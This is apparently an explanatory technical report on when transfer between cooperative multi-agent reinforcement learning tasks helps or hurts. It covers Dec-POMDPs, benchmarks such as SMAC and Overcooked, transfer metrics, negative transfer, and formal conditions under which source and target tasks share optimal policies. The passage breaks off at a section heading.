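# Transferring cooperative skills between multi-agent tasks: when a source task helps a target task

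## Cooperative tasks, joint policies and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. In cooperative tasks, they all receive the same reward, so they succeed or fail as a team. Researchers have applied cooperative methods to path planning and to voltage control in power networks, but most experiments use video games, where a team can practise millions of times at little cost.

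Learning a hard task from scratch is slow, so researchers try to reuse what a team learned in one task, the source task, when it trains on another, the target task. This reuse, called transfer, sometimes saves most of the training but sometimes makes the team perform worse than if it had started from scratch. To say when transfer helps, we first need to define precisely what a task is and what a team learns from it.

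### The task

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as the tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$.

A simplified version of the video game Overcooked can illustrate the symbols. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) introduced this version, in which cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Both players of the standard game see the whole kitchen, but in this example each of the two cooks sees only the half they are standing in.

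- $I$ is the set of agents, here the two cooks.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they carry, how many onions are in the pot and how long it has been cooking. A starting distribution $b_0$ gives the chance that the game begins in each state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. Each cook has six: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. One action from each cook makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and there are 36 of those.
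- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If both cooks step towards the same tile, $T$ might give probability 1 to the state in which neither has moved.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward: 20 when a cook serves a soup, 0 otherwise.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, here the possible contents of one half of the kitchen.
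- $O$ is the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to. Smoke in the kitchen would make it uncertain what a cook sees.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the game ends.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a soup served 100 steps from now counts for about 7.3 instead of 20. Most work uses either $H$ or $\gamma$, not both.

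The task is cooperative because the model has a single reward function $R$ shared by all agents. For example, a cook who carried onions for a hundred steps and a cook who handed over the bowl both receive a reward of 20.

### What a team learns

A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy $\pi$: one local policy $\pi_i$ for each agent. A local policy maps the agent's own history $h_i$ (everything it has observed and done so far) to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. The history matters because a cook who drops a second onion in the pot and walks to the other half of the kitchen can no longer see the pot, and has to remember it. The return is the total reward over an episode, discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1. The value of a joint policy, $V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}_0)$, is its expected return from the start of the game, and an optimal joint policy is

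$$\pi^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi} V^{\pi}(\mathbf{h}_0),$$

where the maximum runs only over policies that respect each agent's limited view.

The number of candidate joint policies is enormous even in a small game. If each cook can receive ten different observations and the game lasts three steps, a cook can face 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 histories. That allows $6^{111}$ deterministic policies per cook and $6^{222}$ for the pair, roughly $10^{172}$. Practical algorithms search far more efficiently than enumeration, but the number of policies helps explain why a head start is attractive.

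The quality of a joint policy depends on how the agents' individual policies fit together. For example, one cook can fetch onions while the other fetches dishes, and swapping their roles may produce just as many soups. But if one cook from each arrangement is paired with the other, both may fetch onions and nobody will bring a dish. An arrangement that is one of several equally good ones, and works only if everybody follows it, is called a convention. Conventions are a large part of why transfer is harder for teams than for a single agent.

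*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes difficulties specific to learning a joint policy. No agent sees enough to choose well alone. The shared reward doesn't show which agents earned it. And because teammates are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing.

The usual response is centralised training for decentralised execution. Training happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined this arrangement, and he treats any training information that the agents will lack during execution as centralised.

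Transfer experiments repeatedly use two algorithms of this kind, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO trains an actor for each agent, which is a neural network that holds the agent's local policy, and a shared critic, which estimates from the global state how much reward the team can still expect. The critic is used only during training. QMIX gives each agent a network that scores its possible actions, and a mixing network combines the agents' scores into one for the team. QMIX constrains the mixing so that a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's score. Each agent can therefore pick its own top-scoring action, and together these choices maximize the team's score.

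The division matters for transfer because a method can reuse the actors, the critic or mixing network, or both. Akula, Perepu and colleagues (2026) reuse both in *ASALT*, a transfer method for teams, and point out that most earlier work reused only the actors.

### The test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most common testbed, SMAC, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. Each task is a small battle in which a separate agent controls each allied unit and the game's scripted program controls the enemy. An agent observes only what lies within a fixed radius of its unit, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. The default reward is based on damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory, but researchers usually report the win rate, the share of battles the team wins.

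Most map names list the armies. In 3m, three marines fight three marines; in 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six. An s stands for stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and a z for zealots, which have to get close to attack. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, three stalkers and five zealots therefore fight three stalkers and six zealots. Some maps require a particular tactic. According to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor to the benchmark, the three stalkers in 3s_vs_5z have to kite the zealots, retreating while shooting so that the zealots never catch up. On the corridor map, six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 small, fast zerglings.

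Overcooked has many layouts, some that make the cooks get in each other's way and others that test how they divide the work. Google Research Football is a simulated football game with short "academy" drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, as well as full matches of five or eleven a side. In the robotic warehouse environment, RWARE, robots on a grid fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back. Each robot sees only the squares around it. The reward comes only on delivery, so a team that has not yet learned to deliver gets almost no signal to learn from.

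### What transfer means

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines transfer as learning an optimal policy for a target task using information from both the source tasks and the target. Learning from scratch is the special case with no source information. Zero-shot transfer is the opposite extreme, in which the team gets no training in the target. Fine-tuning, where the source-trained policy continues training in the target, falls between the two.

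Source and target can differ in any part of the tuple. A third cook may join the kitchen. The wall may come down, so that every cook sees the whole kitchen. The cooks may gain a new action, the soup may take 40 steps instead of 20, or tomato soup may start to earn a reward. These changes rarely happen alone. When a team grows from three marines (3m) to eight (8m), each agent has more units to observe and more enemies to choose among, so a network built for 3m does not fit the inputs and outputs of 8m. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Transfer Learning with Level-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define the source joint policy over $A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ and the target joint policy over $A'_1 \times \dots \times A'_m$, where $n$ and $m$ differ.

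A change of partners is a more unusual case, because the tuple can stay the same while the rest of the joint policy changes. For a cook who cannot influence how a new colleague was trained, the colleague's habits are in effect part of the kitchen's dynamics.

This report concerns reuse from one task to another, which Da Silva and Costa (2019) call intra-agent transfer in *A Survey on Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They distinguish it from inter-agent transfer, in which one agent learns from another, for instance by asking a more experienced teammate which action to take. Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020) survey inter-agent transfer in *Agents Teaching Agents*. It can speed up learning within a single task, without a source task, so its successes are little evidence of which tasks prepare a team for which others. Transfer between tasks usually relies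 on shared optimal behaviour, meaning a joint policy, or part of one, that is good in both.

### Keeping score

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, describe five measures of transfer and find drawbacks in each. Experiments on teams mostly use three of them. Zero-shot return is the return in the target task before any training there. Steps to a fixed share of final return measures learning speed. Akula and colleagues, for example, count the environment steps a team needs to reach 80% of the final reward. Final return is the return at which learning levels off or, in practice, the return when the researchers stop training.

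An invented example shows how these can differ. Three pairs of cooks train in the same target kitchen. One pair starts from scratch, pair A has already trained in a similar kitchen, and pair B has already trained in a kitchen so narrow that each cook learned never to leave their own half. The table gives the average return per game, where 200 means ten soups.

| Target steps (millions) | From scratch | Pair A | Pair B |
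|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| 4 | 100 | 190 | 120 |
| 6 | 160 | 200 | 120 |
| 8 | 190 | 200 | 120 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 120 |

Pair A reaches a return of 160, which is 80% of 200, after 2 million steps, while the pair trained from scratch takes 6 million. Both pairs end at 200, so transfer made learning three times as fast but did not improve the cooks' final performance. Had the researchers stopped at 2 million steps, they would have reported "final" returns of 160 and 40, and the faster learning would have looked like a fourfold gain in skill. The measured speedup also depends on the threshold. At 190 instead of 160, pair A is only twice as fast.

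Transfer can speed up learning without clearly improving final performance. When Akula and colleagues moved a team from 3m to 8m, it needed about 54,000 steps to reach the 80% mark, compared with 510,000 for a team trained from scratch. The final win rates were 0.82 and 0.80, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

Transfer can also be measured with the source task's training steps included. If pair A spent 5 million steps in its first kitchen, it needed 7 million in all to reach 160, more than it would have needed from scratch. Taylor and Stone accept both ways of counting. Ignoring the source steps makes sense if the team already had the skills for some other reason, and counting them makes sense if somebody set up the source task only to reach the target faster. Most of the methods they surveyed left them out. In an early study of coordination, *Transfer Learning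 for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Vrancx, De Hauwere and Nowé, 2011), agents learned in an empty 5-by-5 grid to recognise when another agent was close enough to collide with, and then reused that knowledge in navigation tasks. They collided far less often than agents without transfer, but when the 50,000 source steps were counted, they saved steps only on the two hardest of the five tasks.

### Negative transfer

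Negative transfer occurs when reuse makes a team learn more slowly, or end lower, than a team trained from scratch on the target. Pair B is an example. It starts well ahead of the pair trained from scratch and is still ahead at 4 million steps, so the transfer would look successful in a short experiment. But its cooks never unlearn their habit of keeping to their own halves, and they stay at 120 while the other pair climbs to 200.

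The speed measure can also hide the failure. If each pair's threshold is 80% of its own final return, pair B needs a return of only 96, which it has passed by 1 million steps, so it ranks as the fastest of the three. The threshold has to be the same for every pair, and the natural choice is a percentage of the final return of the team trained from scratch.

The team trained from scratch must also be a fair baseline, with the same learning algorithm and the same number of training steps in the target task. Some studies compare a new transfer method mainly with older transfer methods. This can show which method does the least harm, but not whether any of them helps. Zero-shot returns are also more informative when compared with the return that a team trained from scratch reaches after full training. An untrained team scores close to zero on most of these tasks, so almost any source-trained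 policy beats it. In pairs A and B, the zero-shot return is 30% of what the team trained from scratch eventually reaches.

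## The assumption that two tasks share optimal behaviour

Almost every transfer method needs behaviour that is optimal in the source task to be optimal, or close to it, in the target task. Pair A did well in its new kitchen because its old routine still worked well there. Pair B's cooks had learned never to leave their own halves, which is optimal in a very narrow kitchen but a mistake in a wider one.

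Researchers have often left this condition vague. *Transfer from Multiple MDPs* (2011), a theoretical study of single agents, describes the underlying assumption as source tasks being "somehow similar" to the target. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models one agent that sees the whole state. A Dec-POMDP extends this model.) The phrase can mean at least five things, and a copied policy can fail even when two tasks are similar in some of these senses.

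### Five versions of the assumption

Write $\Pi^*_S$ for the set of all optimal joint policies in the source and $\Pi^*_T$ for the same set in the target. Suppose for now that both tasks have the same agents, observations and actions, so that a joint policy from one can run in the other. The most modest claim about exact optima is that the two sets overlap:

$$\Pi^*_S \cap \Pi^*_T \neq \varnothing.$$

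Overlap guarantees that some policy solves both tasks. But a team usually finishes its source training with one optimum, and nothing in the source reveals whether it is the shared one. Such a team needs containment, meaning that every source optimum is also a target optimum:

$$\Pi^*_S \subseteq \Pi^*_T.$$

Suppose two cooks work around a central counter in the source task, and circling it clockwise is as good as circling it anticlockwise. In the target task, a new shelf gets in the way of anyone going anticlockwise. Clockwise is optimal in both tasks, but a pair that happened to learn anticlockwise still has to unlearn it.

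Exact optimality is a lot to ask of two different tasks, so a more forgiving version asks for one policy $\pi$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in both:

$$V_S^{\pi} \ge V_S^{*} - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_T^{\pi} \ge V_T^{*} - \varepsilon.$$

Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, use a condition of this kind to work out how many policies a single agent needs for a long sequence of tasks, with $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the best possible average reward. In one example, the agent sees a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and must output a number close to a curve, which is $2s - s^2$ in one task and $s^2$ in another. The straight line $\pi(s) = s$ misses each curve by 1/6 on average, within their tolerance of 0.25.

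However, the line is optimal in neither task. An agent that learns the first curve perfectly misses the second by 1/3 on average. Training on the source task alone therefore produces a policy whose error on the target task exceeds the tolerance, even though a good common policy exists.

Two tasks can also agree in some situations and differ in others. For some subset $S'$ of the target's states,

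$$\pi^*_S(s) = \pi^*_T(s) \quad \text{for all } s \in S'.$$

If the target kitchen has its serving hatch on the opposite wall, the cooks can fill the pot as before and only the last walk changes. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "transfer cover" for the target states that source knowledge covers, and notes that even an incomplete policy can give learning a head start. *QMP* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Vuong and colleagues that identifies the states where several tasks have the same optimal behaviour, and pulls the tasks' policies together only in those states. However, sharing optimal behaviour in some states guarantees very little about the return, because cooks who do everything else right but carry the soup to the old hatch earn 0.

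The remaining version covers tasks whose states or actions differ. In the mirror image of a kitchen a source policy is useless as it stands, but it becomes optimal again once somebody swaps left and right in what the cooks see and in how they move. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, made this idea exact for a single agent in a world without chance. They set $O(s,a) = 1$ if some optimal policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and $O(s,a) = 0$ otherwise. A reduction from target to source is then a pair of maps, $\phi$ from target states to source states and $\psi$ from target actions to source actions, with three properties:

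- If $O_S(\phi(s), \psi(a)) = 1$, then $O_T(s,a) = 1$. Anything that looks optimal after translation really is optimal in the target.
- Every optimal source pair has a counterpart: at least one target state and one target action map to it.
- The dynamics match wherever the translated pair is optimal: $\phi(P_T(s,a)) = P_S(\phi(s), \psi(a))$, where $P(s,a)$ is the next state.

Several target states may map to the same source state, so the target task can be larger than the source task. Kim and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that any optimal source policy then gives an optimal target policy. The agent maps its state to a source state with $\phi$, finds the action the source policy would take there, and maps that action back to the target task with a function $g$ that satisfies $\psi(g(a)) = a$.

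They call two tasks alignable if a reduction exists in either direction, a weaker condition than the theorem needs. The kitchens with and without the shelf are alignable because leaving everything unchanged is a valid reduction from the source to the target, but the anticlockwise pair gains nothing. Only a reduction from the target to the source ensures that every source optimum carries over to the target.

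Translation is also harder for a team, because each cook has to translate using only what that cook has seen, whereas Kim and colleagues assume one decision-maker who sees the whole state. Their method depends on demonstrations of other tasks in both worlds, from which it learns the maps.

Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser version of alignment to transfer skills between robot arms with three and four links. They assume there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that $f(s_S)$ and $g(s_T)$ have the same distribution when the states $s_S$ and $s_T$ are those visited by the two optimal policies. They note that this is trivially true for any two tasks if both functions always output 0, so they also train networks to reconstruct the original states from the outputs of $f$ and $g$, which forces the functions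 to keep information about the states.

### Two agents and two actions

The differences are easiest to see in a small game where two agents each choose A or B once, without seeing the other's choice, and receive a shared reward. In the source task, the reward is 10 for AA, 8 for BB and 0 for a mismatch, so a well-trained team plays AA. The table shows the reward the same team gets in three target tasks without further training.

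| Task | AA | BB | AB | BA | Largest change in any reward | Copied policy earns | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | | 10 | 10 |
| Target 1 | 6 | 5 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Target 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Target 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The copied policy is optimal in Target 1, even though every reward differs from the source, because all behaviour that is optimal in the source is also optimal in the target. No other property of the rewards affects whether the copied policy is optimal.

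In Target 2 the copied team has a high zero-shot score, 8 out of 10, but fine-tuning is unlikely to raise it to 10 because the team gets 0 if either agent switches to B alone. AA is now a Pareto-dominated equilibrium, and teams trained from scratch can also get stuck in it.

If agent 2 plays B with probability $p$, agent 1 earns $8(1-p)$ on average from A and $10p$ from B, so B is the better choice only if $p$ is above 4/9. In the copied team $p$ is close to 0, and occasional random exploration won't raise it to 4/9. In a fresh team whose agents start by choosing at random, $p$ is 1/2, so both agents learn to play B and the team ends with a return of 10. The copied team's lower final return is a form of negative transfer.

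On Target 3, by contrast, the copied team earns 0, worse than the 2.5 that two agents choosing at random would average. However, agent 1's half of the policy is still correct, so the team gets 10 the first time agent 2 tries B. Judged by zero-shot return, Target 2 is a success and Target 3 a total failure, but the ranking reverses after a little fine-tuning.

Target 2 is also the source task with the letters A and B exchanged. If both agents relabel their actions, the copied policy is optimal again, so the tasks are alignable even though they share no optimal policy. If only one agent relabels, the result is a mismatch and a reward of 0.

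Even when two tasks have identical sets of optimal joint policies, agents trained in separate teams may fail to coordinate. Suppose we change the source so that AA and BB both give a reward of 10, and let the target be the same game. If two teams train separately, one may settle on AA and the other on BB, each earning 10. Pairing agent 1 from the first team with agent 2 from the second then produces AB, which earns 0.

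AA and BB are two conventions, like the cooks' two ways of dividing up onions and dishes. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) uses the term "cross-play" for the return of a team whose members come from separately trained teams. If training ends in AA or BB with equal probability, cross-play in this game averages 5, while teams whose members trained together score 10.

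Two agents can each follow a local policy from an optimal joint policy and still do badly together, because their local policies may come from different joint policies. If a task has two optimal joint policies, for example, the agents can combine their parts in four ways, and it may be that only the two matching combinations work well. The two tasks must therefore share an optimal joint policy, and both agents must transfer the same one. Methods that recombine agents' policies from different source teams face this problem.

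### What papers on teams assume

Papers on cooperative transfer seldom state these conditions, and the four discussed here leave the assumption implicit. Zhou and colleagues criticise existing transfer methods for handling only the agents' policies and ignoring knowledge of how to coordinate, but this concerns what to transfer, not when two tasks share an optimum. Akula and colleagues observe that the benefit of their method depends on how mismatched the source and target are, but they state no condition on optimal behaviour. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) relies on structure that a set of tasks shares, and leaves open whether the learned cooperation would carry over to very dissimilar tasks. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes negative transfer to outdated knowledge or to tasks with "incompatible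 MDPs".

When multi-agent papers state a condition for transfer, it tends to concern rewards and dynamics. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025), which studies two players who take turns, requires all tasks to have the same states, actions and dynamics. Each task's reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features, $r = \phi^\top \mathbf{w}$, so that only the weights $\mathbf{w}$ differ. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) gives each member of a cooperative team a reward of this form, and reports that both premises of the single-agent theory fail when one agent is replaced by a team. Sharing dynamics and reward features does not ensure that tasks share optimal behaviour. For example, if the target task reverses the sign of $\mathbf{w}$, it still satisfies the condition, but the best behaviour in the source task becomes the worst in the target.

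Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to an explicit guarantee for teams. They give each agent $i$ a vector of capabilities $c_i$, for example its speed and accuracy, and a weight $a_i$ for its influence on events. The weights sum to 1. The reward is linear in the capabilities,

$$R(s) = \sum_i a_i \langle c_i, W s\rangle,$$

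with the same matrix $W$ for every team, and the transition probabilities are linear in the same way. If team $x$ then uses the policy that is optimal for team $y$, its loss compared with its own best policy is at most

$$2\,\frac{s_{max} + \gamma d V_{mid}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\Psi,$$

where $d$ is the number of capabilities, and $s_{max}$ and $V_{mid}$ reflect the size of the rewards and returns. $\Psi$ measures how far apart the teams are. When the influence weights stay fixed, it is the largest gap between the teams in any one capability, after averaging over agents by influence.

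This gives near-optimality in both tasks with a computable $\varepsilon$, and, as one would expect, replacing an agent with little influence reduces performance only slightly. But linearity is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because only the weighted average of the capabilities enters the formulas. A team of one fast and one slow agent with equal influence is therefore the same task as a team of two medium ones, although in most team games the best division of work would differ between the two teams.

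### Similar rewards and similar dynamics

The result by Mahajan and colleagues belongs to a family of bounds that start from how much the rewards and dynamics of two tasks differ. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, prove one for single agents. Let $\delta^r$ be the largest difference in reward between source and target, and $\delta^{TV}$ the total variation distance between their dynamics, which is the most that the probability of any set of next states can differ. For tasks with the same states and actions,

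$$\|Q_T^{\pi^*_T} - Q_T^{\pi^*_S}\|_\infty \le \frac{2\delta^r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma\,\delta^{TV}(R_{max,S} + R_{max,T})}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left side is the largest loss, over all states and first actions, from following the source task's optimal policy in the target task. $R_{max}$ is the largest reward in each task.

The reward term contains a factor of 2 because moving from source to target can lower the reward of the copied policy by at most $\delta^r$ and raise the reward of any rival policy by at most $\delta^r$. In a one-step game, copying therefore loses at most $2\delta^r$. In the A/B game, this bound is 8 for Target 1, 4 for Target 2 and 20 for Target 3, while the true losses are 0, 2 and 10.

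The bound is correct in every case, but it's a misleading guide to choosing a source task. It ranks Target 2 as the closest to the source, yet the copied team gets stuck there. Close rewards aren't necessary for a shared optimum, since multiplying every source reward by 100 wouldn't change what the team should do. They aren't sufficient either, as Target 2 shows.

Whether the best joint policy stays optimal depends on how much the rewards change relative to its lead over the runner-up. In the source task, AA leads BB by 2, so AA is sure to remain optimal only if no reward changes by more than 1.

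Small reward differences keep the loss small in a one-step game, but over long games the differences add up. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100. A reward difference of 0.01 then allows a loss of 2, which is a useful guarantee. A difference of 0.01 in the dynamics allows a loss of 396, which guarantees nothing because it is nearly four times the largest possible loss.

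Another problem with dynamics is that, in a deterministic game, the total variation distance between two tasks reaches its maximum of 1 at any position where they send the agent to different next states. Blocking one corner tile of a kitchen is enough to cause this, even if no good cook ever goes near that corner.

Bossens and Sobey describe more precisely how a change in the task makes an old policy perform worse. If only the dynamics change, each state gives the same reward as before, but the old policy may spend more time in states where it acts badly. If only the rewards change, the old policy visits each state as often as before, and it does worse when the states it visits most now give less reward. In both cases the loss depends on which states the policy visits, and a worst-case difference over all states does not account for that.

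Alam and colleagues use their bound to motivate a practical measure of similarity. They run a random policy in both tasks, train neural networks to predict next states and rewards, and check how badly the source networks predict the target's data. They tested this on simulated robots, including a running robot called HalfCheetah. Some HalfCheetah targets had stiffer joints, and another had a reversed reward, so the robot had to run the opposite way. Among the targets with changed rewards, the reversed task was furthest from the source by this measure.

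The transfer algorithm, APT-RL, adjusts the source policy's influence on learning according to how much better its actions look than the current policy's. It learned the reversed task about as well as an agent trained from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning beat APT-RL on the most similar target task and did worse than training from scratch on the other three.

Alam and colleagues expect their similarity measure to fail on tasks where random behaviour doesn't show what is rewarded. Many cooperative tasks are like this. In the RWARE warehouse, for example, nearly every reward in the networks' data would be 0, so two warehouses that reward different deliveries would look identical.

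A limit on how much tasks differ is more useful when the algorithm knows it. *Provably Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Model Transfer* (2021) considers tasks that have the same states and actions, and whose rewards and dynamics differ by no more than a given limit. Its algorithm uses this limit to decide how much to rely on data from other tasks. The guaranteed bound on the reward lost during learning is never worse than that of a baseline that shares no data between tasks.

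### A shared optimum that nobody can find

Suppose a policy exists that is exactly optimal in every task. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved that finding it can still take exponentially long. They study a family of single-agent tasks under a condition called Weak Proximity, which has two parts:

- All tasks have the same states and actions. For every state and action, the rewards of any two tasks differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation.
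- Some deterministic policy $\pi^*$ is within $\alpha$ of optimal in every task $M$ from the starting state $s_0$:

$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_M^{s_0}(\pi') - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is overlap for a whole family of tasks that also have similar rewards and dynamics. These conditions seem to be all that a transfer method could need.

Two tasks share nearly optimal behaviour when the differences between them are tiny. Malik and colleagues scale the return to lie between 0 and 1 over a game of $H$ steps. By a standard result, the Simulation Lemma, any policy's return then changes by at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$ from one task to another, where $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$ bound the differences in rewards and transitions. If both are far smaller than $1/H$, the optimal policy for one task is nearly optimal for all of them. This can fail when $\xi_r$ is around $1/H$, because over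 $H$ steps such differences can add up to the entire return.

The hard case is a tree, the same for all tasks, in which the agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level. Halfway down, the tree has branched into $2^{H/2-1}$ subtrees. One of them contains a path with a total reward of 1 in every task. In each of the other subtrees, exactly one path has a total reward of 1, and which path depends on the task. The reward is spread along the lower part of the path in amounts of about $1/H$, so the rewards of two tasks at any given state never differ by more than about $1/H$.

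Any single task is easy to solve. The agent picks a subtree, checks the states a short way down until it finds one that gives a reward, and follows the rewards to the bottom. In a game of 100 steps, with the smallest search effort the proof allows, this takes about two million queries, where each query checks what an action does in a state.

But the path the agent finds this way almost certainly works only in that task. The path that works in every task lies in one of $2^{49}$ (about 560 trillion) subtrees, and searching the others gives no information about which one, so the agent has to search them one at a time.

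Malik and colleagues show that any algorithm needs on the order of $\min\{|A|^H, 2^d\}$ queries to get within 1/4 of the best average return, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe each state and action. This holds even if the algorithm can jump to any state. A similar limit applies to an agent that trains on some tasks to solve a new one faster than from scratch. Both limits also hold when the tasks have identical rewards and their dynamics differ by about $1/H$. In the tree, the tasks' optimal policies overlap, but containment fails about as badly as it can, so an agent that stops at the first source optimum it finds has roughly one chance in 560 trillion of having found the shared one.

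Malik and colleagues restore efficiency with a condition they call Strong Proximity. The shared policy now has to be near-optimal from every state, and not only from the start:

$$V_M^{s}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_M^{s}(\pi') - \alpha \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and task } M.$$

The tree violates the assumption that two tasks share optimal behaviour, because no single policy can be optimal for two tasks in a subtree where the rewarded path depends on the task.

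Under Strong Proximity, if all tasks have the same deterministic transitions, a simple algorithm can build one sequence of actions step by step. At each step it samples many tasks, tries each action in each of them, adds the reward to an estimate of the best return from the next state, and keeps the action with the highest average total. The final policy falls short of the best average return by at most $\epsilon + 3\alpha H + 3\beta H$, where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the user chooses and $\beta$ is the error in the estimates.

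This guarantee doesn't depend on the reward difference $\xi_r$, so the rewards can differ by any amount. That matches Target 1, where every reward changed but the optimum stayed the same.

"Efficient" here means that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For 100 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about nine million sampled tasks per step. Malik and colleagues describe their setting as a toy, and conclude that a necessary and sufficient condition probably lies between the weak and strong conditions.

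The negative result applies to teams too, since a single agent is a team of one. The positive result is harder to extend. Behaviour that is near-optimal from every state must cover the states that arise only when a teammate does something unexpected, and a team that always follows its own conventions rarely visits those states.

### When the optimal policies conflict

Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that some tasks require different actions in the same state. Their method, QMP, is for one agent learning several tasks at the same time. There is no finished source task to transfer from, but the agent must still choose which behaviour to reuse.

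Earlier methods pulled all the tasks' policies towards a common average, which produces wrong actions wherever the tasks conflict. In QMP each task keeps its own policy and its own Q-function, an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. When the agent practises task 1, every task's policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the one that task 1's Q-function scores highest. Only task 1's policy and Q-function learn from the result, using task 1's rewards, so the other policies can influence what the agent tries without changing its goal.

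Because Task 1's own policy is always among the candidates, Zhang and colleagues can prove, for a finite set of actions, that borrowing never makes the policy improvement step worse. The guarantee doesn't require any two tasks to share an optimum.

QMP was tested on a simulated robot arm with five tasks. Four shared some subgoals, and the fifth required the arm to stay still. QMP passed a 90% success rate after half a million steps, and the next best method needed three times as many steps to converge. When the agent chose among the policies at random, it reached only 60%. In the first task, the agent borrowed less from the stay-still policy than from the policies of the other three tasks.

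In two sets of manipulation tasks without direct conflicts, a method that simply pulls the policies together also did very well. Selective borrowing is most valuable when the tasks' optimal behaviours conflict.

Agents could use such a switch separately or as a team, and the choice matters in the A/B game. If each agent switches separately, the switch can repair Target 3, because B scores 10 for agent 2 as long as agent 1 plays A. It changes nothing in Target 2, where B scores 0 and A scores 8 when the teammate plays A, so both agents keep A. To move away from AA, the team has to compare the scores of whole joint policies, and BB has to be one of them. A team that has only learned AA can't supply BB, but another team that settled for 8 in the source could.

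## From a small team to a larger one, and back

An ordinary neural network trained on 5m_vs_6m can't run on 8m_vs_9m, even though the marines, their weapons and the aim of the battle are the same. A human player who had mastered the smaller battle would expect to do reasonably well in the larger one. Researchers have several ways to make the network run on the larger task, but the best joint policy for five marines may still not be any good for eight.

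### Why an ordinary network does not fit

The first layer of a standard network multiplies the input by a matrix of learned weights, with one column for each number in the input. In SMAC's default settings, a marine in 5m_vs_6m observes 55 numbers: five about itself and the moves open to it, and five for each of its four teammates and six enemies. In 8m_vs_9m it observes 85, so 30 of them have no column in a network trained on 5m_vs_6m. The existing columns are also misaligned, because the positions that held the first teammate's data now hold the seventh enemy's.

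The output has the same problem. The network produces one score per action, and each enemy adds an "attack this one" action, so the marine has 12 actions in the smaller battle and 15 in the larger. Critics take the global state as input, which also grows with the armies, and QMIX's mixing network takes one score from each agent.

This kind of input growth is common outside StarCraft. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a grid task in which agents spread out to occupy a set of targets. Each agent's observation has $5 + 3N$ numbers, with the $3N$ part giving the relative position of each of the $N$ targets and whether it is still free. The observation has 35 numbers at $N = 10$ and 305 at $N = 100$.

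The crudest remedy is to build the network for the largest expected team and leave the unused slots empty. This works only for teams up to that size.

### Networks that accept any number of teammates

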